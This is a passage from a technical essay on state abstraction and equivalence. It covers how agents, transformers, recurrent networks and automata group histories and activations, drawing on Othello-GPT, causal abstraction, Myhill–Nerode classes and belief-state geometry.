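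The paper doesn't measure how much of the board the legal moves determine, but they can't determine all of it. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Once the row, column and diagonals through a disc are all full, its colour can no longer affect whether any move is legal, although it still counts towards the final score. A network that only predicts legal moves doesn't need that colour. Probing for the colour of such discs could help show whether Othello-GPT keeps more of the board than its task requires.

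Later work has extended the Othello result without resolving this question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Yuan and Søgaard that found strikingly similar board representations in larger, more recent models. Those models were also playing Othello, so both explanations remain open. *Mechanistic Indicators* also cautions that a network able to track an Othello board might not be able to track the wider world, which is open-ended and noisy. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids probes and assesses how well a model tracks a chess game by analysing the legal moves available in later positions. This tests what a position allows a player to do and leaves open how the model stores the board.

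In an earlier experiment, *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trained two transformers on a grid world whose layout changes from one task to the next. One was given the layout at every step. The other was mainly given the initial layout and the actions taken since, though in half of its training it was also given the layout just before the end.

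Probes for the types of objects next to the agent scored 84.4 out of 100 on the model that received the board layout at every step and 75.2 on the other model. Probes for the whole board scored 56.6 on the first model and 64.4 on the second. The first model may have scored lower here because a model that receives the board at every step doesn't need to store as much of it. Neither whole-board score shows a complete internal map, since repeating the initial layout would have scored 82.2.

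### Learned states for language-model agents

The states in a more recent study are explicit data, so there is no need to infer them from activations. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment. Such an agent usually receives the full record of its observations and actions at every step. Chittepu and colleagues replaced this record with a short set of named fields, written as text, that a Python program updates:

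new state = φ(old state, latest observation, last action).

In one household task, the fields include the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is carrying and which phase of the task it has reached. The agent ran on the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, which also wrote and revised the programs. A genetic algorithm selected among the programs, favouring shorter states but requiring the agent to keep at least 90% of its original success rate. The agent was not changed during the search.

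This requirement is even looser than preserving the best action, because the agent may act quite differently as long as it still succeeds. The paper compares it with stricter requirements. Let J be the agent's success rate with the full record, J′ its success rate with the short state, and B the difference between its action probabilities in the two cases, added up over the steps of a task. Then

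J − J′ ≤ |J − J′| ≤ B.

Keeping B small preserves behaviour. Keeping |J − J′| small preserves the success rate but would also rule out a large improvement. The researchers limited only the loss of success, J − J′. Of the three limits, this one allows the shortest states.

On 254 test tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the short learned states and 80.2% with the full record, a difference within the margin of error. The learned states reduced the average amount of text the agent read by up to 71% in household tasks and 57% in science tasks. But the reduction was only 7% in household tasks that involved two objects, and in one group of science tasks the learned states were slightly longer than the full record. Keeping only the most recent part of the record, at about the same length as the learned states, lowered success by 10 percentage points.

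To find out which fields mattered, the researchers divided them into eight groups and hid one group at a time from the agent, while the program kept updating the full state. Across eight kinds of task, hiding any one of seven groups significantly lowered the success rate. Hiding the fields that track progress lowered it most, by 36.1 percentage points. Hiding the record of where the agent had already searched lowered it by 29.1 points, and hiding the agent's current location lowered it by 5.2.

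Some fields were essential even though the agent never mentioned them in its reasoning. In a task of cleaning an object and putting it away, hiding the fields that recorded which objects were clean reduced the success rate from 73% to 4%. The agent found the object, then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

The reverse also happened in household tasks, where the agent referred to the fields describing its target more often than to any other group, yet hiding them had no measurable effect. The prompt already stated the goal, so the agent could get the same information there. Jong and Stone note that, in general, if a state contains two copies of a necessary variable, a program can lose either copy but not both. Hiding one group at a time therefore cannot show which groups are safe to remove together.

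## Equivalent states defined inside a neural network

The fields in an agent's short state have names, so Chittepu and colleagues could hide a group of them and count how often the agent still succeeded. An activation has no named fields, but a researcher can overwrite all of it. Choose one layer and one position, run the network up to that point, replace the activation there with another list of numbers h, and run the remaining layers as usual. If F(h) is the output that results, two activations h and h′ are *equivalent* when

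F(h) = F(h′).

The replacement can be any list of the right length. If it comes from another run of the same network, the operation is a *swap*, which researchers call an interchange intervention or activation patching.

This relation is an equivalence relation because equality is one. A programmer who merges search states has to propose a grouping and then check it, whereas the later layers of a trained network already determine the grouping, and the difficulty is finding it.

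If each layer passes its output only to the next, two states h and h′ at one layer are equivalent exactly when the next layer, Λ, maps them to equivalent states Λ(h) and Λ(h′), because the rest of the computation is the same for both. This resembles a bisimulation in which the only action is running the next layer.

### A network with two hidden numbers

Suppose a network's hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output is max(0, h₁ + h₂). The function max(0, x), called ReLU, is common in neural networks. The states (3, 1) and (0, 4) both give 4, so they are equivalent, along with every other state on the line h₁ + h₂ = 4. All states with h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0 give 0, so that half of the plane is a single equivalence class.

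If the network has a second output, h₁ − h₂, the states (3, 1) and (0, 4) are no longer equivalent, because this output is 2 for the first and −4 for the second. Wherever h₁ + h₂ is positive, each class is a single point, because the two outputs determine the state. h₁ is half their sum and h₂ is half their difference. Elsewhere the ReLU output stays at 0, and states are equivalent if they have the same h₁ − h₂. For example, (1, −1), (0, −2) and (−1, −3) all give 0 and 2. They lie on a ray that starts at (1, −1) and runs down and to the left.

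| Outputs computed from the state | States equivalent to (3, 1) | States equivalent to (−1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, h₁ + h₂) | the line h₁ + h₂ = 4 | the half-plane h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0 |
| h₁ − h₂ | the line h₁ − h₂ = 2 | the line h₁ − h₂ = 2 |
| both | (3, 1) alone | the ray from (1, −1) through (0, −2) |

Which states are equivalent therefore depends on every output computed from them. Adding an output can split classes but never merge them, because equivalent states must then agree on the new output as well as the old ones. If the outputs are max(0, h₁ + h₂) and h₁ − h₂, for example, someone who examined only the first would wrongly conclude that how the total is divided between h₁ and h₂ does not affect the network's behaviour.

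The classes also depend on which states we allow. If h₁ and h₂ come from an earlier ReLU, neither can be negative, so the only allowed state in the half-plane is (0, 0).

In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), Benfenati and Marta construct such quotients for every layer of a smooth network. They measure the length of a path through activation space by how much the output changes along it, and merge two points if the distance between them is zero. All points in a class then give the same output. Two points with equal outputs can still be in different classes if the output changes along every path between them. If the output is h², for example, 2 and −2 both give 4, but any path from one to the other passes through 0. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) extends the construction to ReLU layers, excluding the boundaries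 where the function has a kink, such as the line h₁ + h₂ = 0 in the toy network.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) explains that redundancy of this kind is unavoidable if a later layer is narrower. The toy network with one output is an example, since it maps two numbers to one. Layer widths alone do not guarantee such redundancy in a typical language model. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, for example, has activations of 768 numbers at every layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its output is far wider than its activations.

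### What must stay fixed in a language model

In a language model, F also depends on the surrounding prompt. Suppose two activations differ only in whether they represent a car as red or blue. They could be equivalent when the prompt is a question about how many wheels the car has, but not when it is about the car's colour. We can say that a difference doesn't matter to the model in general only if the activations are equivalent across a stated range of prompts. In Pac-Man's path problem, the direction Pac-Man faces meets the corresponding requirement, because it makes no difference wherever he is and whichever pellets remain.

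We also have to decide how much of the output counts. Two activations may give the same distribution for the next token and different distributions later. The stricter definition requires that for every continuation w,

F(h, w) = F(h′, w),

where F(h, w) is the model's output after w has followed the replacement. The probability of generating a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Activations that meet the stricter condition therefore make every possible text equally likely. Comparing only the next token is like stopping partition refinement before it examines where any action leads.

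A difference in a model's internal state may affect its output only several tokens later, as rhyming couplets show. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a couplet and replaced the activation at the line break with one from a line with a different rhyme. The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions followed the new rhyme, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although probes could predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. These two models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the replacement left that word's activations unchanged.

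In Qwen and Llama, the line-break activations are thus nearly interchangeable for rhyming, but only while the earlier word's activations stay in place. The experiment used five pairs of prompts per model and recorded only the rhyme, so the activations may have differed in their other effects.

A transformer makes earlier positions available to later ones by storing two kinds of lists, *keys* and *values*. A key helps determine how much attention a later token pays to a position, and a value is what that position then contributes. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that the stored keys and values from all layers and positions form an exact internal state. New tokens never alter the existing entries. If X is the stored collection and w the next token, there are fixed functions φ and η such that

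new X = φ(X, w) and output after w = η(X, w).

Here φ corresponds to the successor function of a search problem, with tokens as actions. The collection X doesn't include the model's prediction for w, so *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes each step by the stored keys and values together with the final-layer activation, from which the model computes that prediction.

This division makes the choice of layer important. Replacing the activation after the last layer can change only the next-token distribution, because later positions cannot access that activation. Replacing an activation at an earlier layer also changes the keys and values that later layers compute at that position, and all later positions can use them.

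One activation is a small part of the whole state. GPT-2 small stores 18,432 numbers in keys and values for each token, or nearly 19 million for its maximum of 1,024 tokens. Replacing a single activation is like overwriting one variable in a search state.

| Search problem | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | stored keys and values, plus the current final-layer activation |
| Action | next token |
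| Successor | the stored lists extended by the new token's keys and values |
| Available actions | every token, in every state |
| Goal test | no counterpart |
| Cost of an action | no counterpart |

When we compare states in a language model, the output distribution takes the place of the goal test, but producing an output doesn't end the process. In the corridor, 3L and 3R could merge because the plan stopped at the goal. A language model can receive more text until it reaches its length limit, so a difference between two states has more time to affect later outputs. A network's layers also produce a series of intermediate states within each step, and search has no equivalent.

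The full collection of keys and values is closer to a world state than to a search state. Pakniyat calls it minimal, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The collection grows with every token, so texts of different lengths can never produce the same one. In this respect it resembles a search state that includes a count of moves. Much of the collection may be unnecessary. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on four tasks with long inputs, in which the models dropped the keys and values of tokens that received little attention. In some cases they kept only an eighth of the collection and still came close to the full model's results.

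### A difference that some models ignore exactly

Many transformers apply *layer normalization* before each step that uses the residual stream. It subtracts the average of an activation's entries from each entry, then divides the results by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (2, 4, 6) all become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Pakniyat shows that adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the output, and that multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes it only because of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

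The rest of the network may still respond to at least one of these changes, because the stream also carries the original numbers forward. Suppose the next update adds (1, 0, 0). The three lists become (2, 2, 3), (12, 12, 13) and (3, 4, 6). The first two still differ by 10 in every entry, so the next normalization makes them the same. The third no longer matches them, because its first two entries are unequal.

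Adding a constant to every entry therefore makes no difference at any later layer or position, provided the model normalizes the stream before every use, including the final output. This holds for every prompt and continuation, so it is as exact as dropping facing direction from a path search. Multiplying every entry by the same number leaves the output unchanged only after the last update. Many newer models use a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the average, so adding a constant can change their output.

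Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many more directions have no effect on a model's output. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some vector v to an activation to change the output, for example to make it more formal or more polite. They call two vectors equivalent if adding the same multiple of either one has the same effect on the output, for every prompt and every multiple. They approximate the later layers by a matrix J, which gives the change in each output score for a small change in each entry of the activation. If J · v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect under this approximation.

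The argument requires a single v₀ that satisfies the equation for every prompt, even though J varies with the prompt. J also has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation, so such a v₀ is not guaranteed to exist. The paper does not prove that it exists, but infers it from earlier work on large networks.

The experiments added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to v in one Llama model and one Qwen model, and classifiers scored the generated text for five traits. On average, the scores shifted by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, a direction at right angles to v may still affect the network's output, and a politeness score doesn't measure most other changes in the text. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors more than 90 degrees apart also had similar effects. This could mean many vectors are equivalent, or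 that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

### Dropping variables and merging values

Researchers often want a simpler description of a whole network, with a few named variables in place of thousands of numbers. The theory of *causal abstraction* sets a standard for such descriptions. The simpler model must predict what the network does when it runs normally and also when someone sets its internal values by hand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, consider abstractions in which each variable of the simpler model stands for its own separate group of network variables. They call these *constructive* and break them down into three operations:

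- *Marginalization* drops a variable.
- *Variable merge* combines several variables into one.
- *Value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same.

Their example is a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂

and outputs ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). For inputs of 7 and 2, the hidden values are 5, 0 and 9, and the output is 7.

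Marginalization removes y₃, and the simpler model computes the output as ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂). Facing direction is removed from a Pac-Man state in the same way, but y₃ does affect the network's output. Changing it by hand from 9 to 11 would raise the output from 7 to 8. The simpler model is still correct because it makes no predictions about changes to y₃. A variable's absence from an abstraction is therefore not evidence that it has no effect on the network.

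Dropping a variable is harder when chance is involved. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, allow it only if the variable feeds at most one other variable. For example, if one coin toss controls two lamps, the lamps always match. A model that left out the toss and gave each lamp its own random rule would lose that connection. In a network without randomness, each later variable can recompute the missing value from the inputs, so this problem doesn't arise.

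Variable merge then combines y₁ and y₂ into a single variable whose values are pairs, such as (5, 0). No values are lost, but an intervention on the simpler model can no longer set y₁ and y₂ separately.

Finally, value merge reduces each pair to "yes" if y₁ is positive and "no" otherwise. The resulting model returns x₁ for "yes" and x₂ for "no", which is correct for every input.

But a value merge also has to satisfy a condition, which Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the *abstract invariance condition*: two values may merge only if they have the same effects on later variables, as the simpler model describes them. If τ gives the merged version of each value and f computes the next variables, then

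τ(a) = τ(b) must imply τ(f(a)) = τ(f(b)),

whatever values any random factors take. A bisimulation has a similar requirement, that merged states must lead to merged states.

The last step of the example breaks this condition. When the inputs are 1 and 2, y₃ is 3. If we then replace (y₁, y₂) with (5, 0), the pair from inputs of 7 and 2, the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4. If we instead use (1, 0), the pair from inputs of 3 and 2, it outputs 2. Both pairs count as "yes", so the simpler model predicts x₁, which is 1, in both cases. Geiger and colleagues present the simpler model as a constructive abstraction, but it matches the network only when nobody changes the hidden values. The output depends on the total y₁ + y₂, so we can safely merge only pairs with the same total, as in the toy network with one output.

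A merge that breaks the condition leaves the effect of the merged value ambiguous. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, an analyst groups two insurance plans as "cheap", although one has a 90% chance of paying a claim and the other has a 10% chance. One company mostly offers the better plan, and another mostly offers the worse one. From their figures, a customer with a cheap plan has a 74% chance of payment at the first company and a 26% chance at the second. Xia and Bareinboim resolve this by letting "cheap" stand for a probability distribution over the two plans. This makes the merged model usable, but the difference between the plans still affects the outcome.

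*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a successful value merge. The network receives two pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1, and determines whether the inputs match in both pairs or differ in both. For the first pair, it computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). This gives (0, 0) if the inputs match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ. The next layer uses only the sum of these two values, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) can merge into a single value, "different".

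This merge covers only values that inputs can produce. The paper's rule classifies a pair of equal hidden numbers as "same", which would be wrong for (1, 1). No input produces that pair, but a researcher could insert it by hand.

### Duplicate neurons and changes of coordinates

A network can also be redundant even when every difference between its states affects its output. Suppose two neurons always compute the same number a, and the next layer multiplies one copy by 2 and the other by 3. Since 2a + 3a = 5a, a single neuron with a weight of 5 could replace both. This removes a variable but doesn't merge any values of a, because different values still have different effects. Similarly, a state in a search program could store Pac-Man's position twice. Combining neurons that are only nearly identical changes the output slightly, by an amount that can be bounded.

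Another kind of redundancy lies in the choice of coordinates. In the toy network with one output, we could describe each state by

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₂ − h₁)/√2,

which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The output becomes max(0, √2 · u). The state (3, 1) turns into about (2.8, −1.4), and (0, 4) into (2.8, 2.8). The rotation itself merges nothing, since every state keeps its own pair of coordinates. But the output no longer involves v, so v can be dropped just as facing direction can. Before the rotation, neither h₁ nor h₂ could be dropped on its own.

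The rotated numbers work only with the adjusted weights. If we put (2.8, −1.4) into the original network, the output is about 1.4 instead of 4, so the original and rotated lists are not equivalent activations. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, states the general rule. Multiplying an activation h by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W that read it by the reverse rotation Qᵀ leaves their product unchanged:

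(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW.

This equivalence is between whole networks, each with its own weights and activations, whereas equivalent activations belong to one network with fixed weights. Han notes that the rule is exact for any rotation in a plain network of successive layers. In a transformer, fewer rotations leave the output exactly unchanged, because of normalization and because many components share the residual stream.

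Confusing the two kinds of equivalence can lead to wrong conclusions about behaviour. Han damaged a language model and then trained it to restore its original activations, measuring success with a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. The score reached about 0.99 out of 1, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times the original's. Training the model to match the original's outputs instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, without making the activations more similar. Activations that are the same except for a rotation don't guarantee the same behaviour unless the later weights account for that rotation.

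Choosing suitable coordinates can reveal a grouping that is already there. The obvious algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects checks each pair and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on this task, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to groups of individual neurons until they rotated one layer's activations. A rotation is a mild change of description, and allowing arbitrary one-to-one recodings would make such matches much easier to find.

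## Grouping input histories by what can follow them

A network's later layers determine which activations it treats alike, but the task determines which input histories are interchangeable and therefore which activations the network should treat alike. Automata theory has had a definition of interchangeable histories since the 1950s.

Take a *language* in the technical sense, a set of strings, and suppose a machine must accept the strings in the set and reject all others. Two strings s and t are equivalent if, for every continuation w,

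sw is in the language exactly when tw is,

where sw means s followed by w, and w can be empty. This is the *Myhill–Nerode relation*, named after the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Unlike the similar condition for equivalent activations, it compares the strings themselves and doesn't refer to any particular machine.

### Remainders as states

Suppose a machine reads a binary number from left to right and must accept it if it is divisible by 3. The strings 10 and 101 stand for 2 and 5. Appending k more digits with value w turns these into 2 · 2ᵏ + w and 5 · 2ᵏ + w. The results differ by 3 · 2ᵏ, so either both are divisible by 3 or neither is. The two strings are therefore equivalent, and the same argument works for any two strings whose values leave the same remainder after division by 3.

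Strings with different remainders are not equivalent. The empty continuation separates remainder 0 from the other two, because only a number with remainder 0 is acceptable. Appending the digit 1 separates remainders 1 and 2, because it turns 1 into 11, which is 3, and 10 into 101, which is 5, and only 3 is a multiple of 3. There are therefore exactly three classes.

| Remainder | Some strings in the class | Class after a 0 | Class after a 1 | Accept? |
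|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11, 110, the empty string | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1, 100, 111 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 10, 101, 1000 | 1 | 2 | no |

Equivalent strings stay equivalent when the same digit is added to the end of both, so the current class and the next digit determine the next class. The classes can therefore serve as the states of a machine called a *deterministic finite automaton*. Two states would be too few, because two of the strings 11, 1 and 10 would lead to the same state, and the machine would then respond to them identically whatever followed.

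The *Myhill–Nerode theorem* generalises this. A language is *regular*, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it, exactly when it has finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class. The language of balanced brackets is not regular. A string with three unclosed brackets needs a different ending from one with four, so each depth of nesting is a separate class, and there is no limit to the depth.

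### Automata inside recurrent networks

A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and computes a new hidden state from the old one and the token. Unlike a transformer, it carries nothing forward except this hidden state. If we train such a network on a regular language, we can compare its hidden states with the states of the smallest automaton that recognises the language.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) follows a network through training on a task with only two classes. After every digit, the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The researchers extracted an automaton from the network after each pass through the training data. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data, with a separate state for each history. Around the time the training error reached zero,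 the states merged until the automaton was finite, and the network began to answer correctly on all data.

The training objective does not directly reward merging. According to the paper, mergers happen because the output varies continuously with the hidden state. Suppose two training sequences have the same correct output and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other sequence's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct one, so merging the two states can be the fastest way to reduce the error.

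Researchers have tried to extract automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s, usually by looking for clusters of hidden states, with mixed results. Zeng and Smyth found that the clusters became unstable on longer sequences. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) reports that a linear function decoded hidden states very well, but it mapped them to small groups of states in the smallest automaton for the language rather than to single states.

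In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the clustering idea on 59 regular languages, most of them defined by random automata with up to 12 states. They analysed 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate, using about 10,000 hidden states from each. Given the correct automaton state for every hidden state, a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly in 91% of the networks, and a second type of linear classifier could do so in 74%.

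Finding the classes without those labels was harder. The researchers counted a clustering as perfect if no cluster mixed hidden states from different automaton states, even if it split one automaton state among several clusters. The standard k-means method was perfect in 58% of networks with eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Another method was perfect in almost 99%, but it sometimes split 2,500 points into about 1,500 clusters, fewer than two points per cluster on average.

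The need for extra clusters suggests that the networks kept distinctions the language doesn't require. To show how this can happen, the researchers also built networks by hand that have a cluster for every combination of automaton state and last symbol read. Once the state is known, the last symbol, like Pac-Man's facing direction, makes no difference to what can follow. When the clustering was perfect, the researchers could extract an automaton with too many states and reduce it to the correct one by the usual methods.

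The version published at the ACL conference, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024), adds context-free languages, a wider family that includes balanced brackets. Clustering was substantially less accurate on these languages, and the researchers conclude that it isn't a reliable way to abstract networks used for tasks such as natural language processing. Balanced brackets have infinitely many classes, so no finite set of clusters could be correct for strings of every length.

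### Good predictions from wrong groupings

A model that groups histories correctly should allow the same set of continuations after any two histories in the same class, and different sets after histories in different classes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these two requirements into tests that don't require access to the model's activations.

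They first show why checking the next token is not enough. In a variant of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that stores nothing about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. Two boards can also allow the same moves for a long time before a difference appears. For one pair of boards, some sequences of four moves are legal on only one of them, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

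Vafa and colleagues therefore look at the *boundary* between two states. It contains the continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and that stay legal from both until their last token. A model's boundary between two histories has the same definition, except that a token counts as legal if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. They use the boundaries in two metrics:

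- For *compression*, they take two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the model scores 1 if its own boundary is empty too, and 0 otherwise.
- For *distinction*, they take two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as distinguishing them, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that really does.

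The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. The researchers wrote each route as an origin and destination followed by directions such as "east" and "north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. A state is the current intersection paired with the destination, so 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

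| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location found by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations. A linear probe could recover the location from the model's activations 91% of the time. The activations therefore mostly contained the information needed to group the routes correctly, but the model's behaviour didn't follow that grouping.

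The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, the two models trained on shortest routes completed a valid journey only 6% and 4% of the time. The random-walk model always completed one, even though it had passed only half of the compression tests. In this case, failing to distinguish different states seems to have done more harm than distinguishing between histories that lead to the same state.

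Some of the low scores may reflect the training data. Training on shortest routes does not teach a model to give much probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. The threshold also makes the compression test strict, since probabilities of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another would count as a disagreement.

The same metrics distinguish two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked similar in tests of legal moves and in probes. The version trained on random synthetic games usually grouped openings that led to the same board, while the version trained on championship games usually didn't. The championship version also failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves.

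GPT-4 correctly answered every fully specified logic puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. GPT-4 and the other language models tested are now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. However, a model of any age can predict well and still group histories incorrectly, because some differences between histories rarely affect the next token.

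### Belief states

These metrics depend only on whether a continuation is possible. For random processes, we can use its probability instead, and treat two histories as equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. The resulting classes are called *causal states* in *computational mechanics*, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems.

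A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a simple source of random sequences. It has a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's *belief state* is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. If b(i) is the present probability of state i and the next token is x, the new belief is

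new b(j) = Σ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x),

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j. The sum runs over i, and P(x) is the total for all j, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its three hidden states are called Zero, One and Random here. Zero emits 0 and moves to One, which emits 1 and moves to Random. Random emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to Zero. An observer who doesn't know where the process is in its cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, the observer updates these probabilities as follows.

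| State before | Belief | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 for Random, 1/3 for Zero and 0 for One. If the second token is 0, the same calculation gives Zero and One a probability of 1/2 each.

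After the history 10, the next token is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after 01, because the only path that produces 01 ends in Random, which emits a random digit. Suppose the next token is 0 in both cases. After 100, the process must be in One, so the following token must be 1. After 010, it must be in Zero, so the following token must be 0. A predictor that merged 10 and 01 would predict the next token equally well, but could no longer correctly predict the one after it.

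This process has three hidden states but seven belief states. In three of the belief states, the observer is certain of the hidden state, and these three correspond to the causal states. The other four occur only at the start, while the observer is still working out the position in the cycle. The observer becomes certain after at most three tokens and stays certain from then on.

### Infinitely many beliefs from three hidden states

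In many processes, the observer can never become certain of the hidden state. One example is Mess3, which also has three hidden states, each with its own token. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x or moves to each of the other two with probability x. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability α, or each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. Let x be 0.15 and α be 0.6, so the process stays with probability 0.7 and emits each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2.

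Suppose the observer sees the first state's token repeatedly. The probability of the first state rises from 0.33 to 0.60, then to 0.73, 0.79 and 0.81, approaching 9/11 (about 0.82) without reaching it. Each extra token produces a new belief that implies a different forecast for the next token, so no two of these histories can be merged. Perfect prediction therefore requires infinitely many states, even though the machine generating the sequence has only three.

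We can draw the beliefs as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token acts as a function that maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the beliefs after many tokens lie in copies within copies, which form a fractal. John and David compare this process in *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure* to a "chaos game", in which a point is moved repeatedly by randomly chosen functions and gradually traces out a fractal.

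Nearby beliefs in this triangle give similar forecasts, so a network with limited precision can merge them with little loss of forecast accuracy. A finite automaton has no meaningful distance between its states, so it has no almost-identical states to merge.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3. Its activations had 64 numbers. They then used linear regression to look for a matrix W and a constant c such that

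belief ≈ W · activation + c.

In the final layer, they found a flat, two-dimensional image of the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The image emerged gradually during training and held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

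Beliefs and next-token forecasts determine each other in Mess3, so this experiment cannot show which of them the network represents. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token forecast. The distances between the network's representations of these states fit the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-token forecasts. (R² is the share of variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.)

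The belief states of this second process did not appear in any single layer, including the final one. The researchers recovered them only by combining the activations of all layers. The final layer's activation affects only the next-token prediction, so it can drop a distinction that matters only for later tokens, as long as another layer keeps it.

To predict perfectly, a recurrent network must retain every such distinction in its hidden state, because it has no other access to the past. A transformer could in principle recompute these distinctions from earlier positions. It also doesn't have to store beliefs in a linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-digit task perfectly without doing so.

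A linear image of the belief states in a network's activations shows that the network has kept the distinctions an ideal predictor needs, but not that it has discarded all others. Histories that share a belief will usually have activations that differ in other dimensions, and regression can't show whether later layers use those differences.

### How attention limits the update

Exact updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the last. Attention instead collects contributions from all earlier positions at once and adds them up. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a transformer with a single layer can do under this constraint. They proposed that attention starts from the belief before any tokens and adds the change that each token would cause if it were the only one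 observed:

constrained belief = P(state) + Σ [P(state | one token) − P(state)].

In Mess3, the effect of a token n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55 for the previous token and 0.30 for the one before it.

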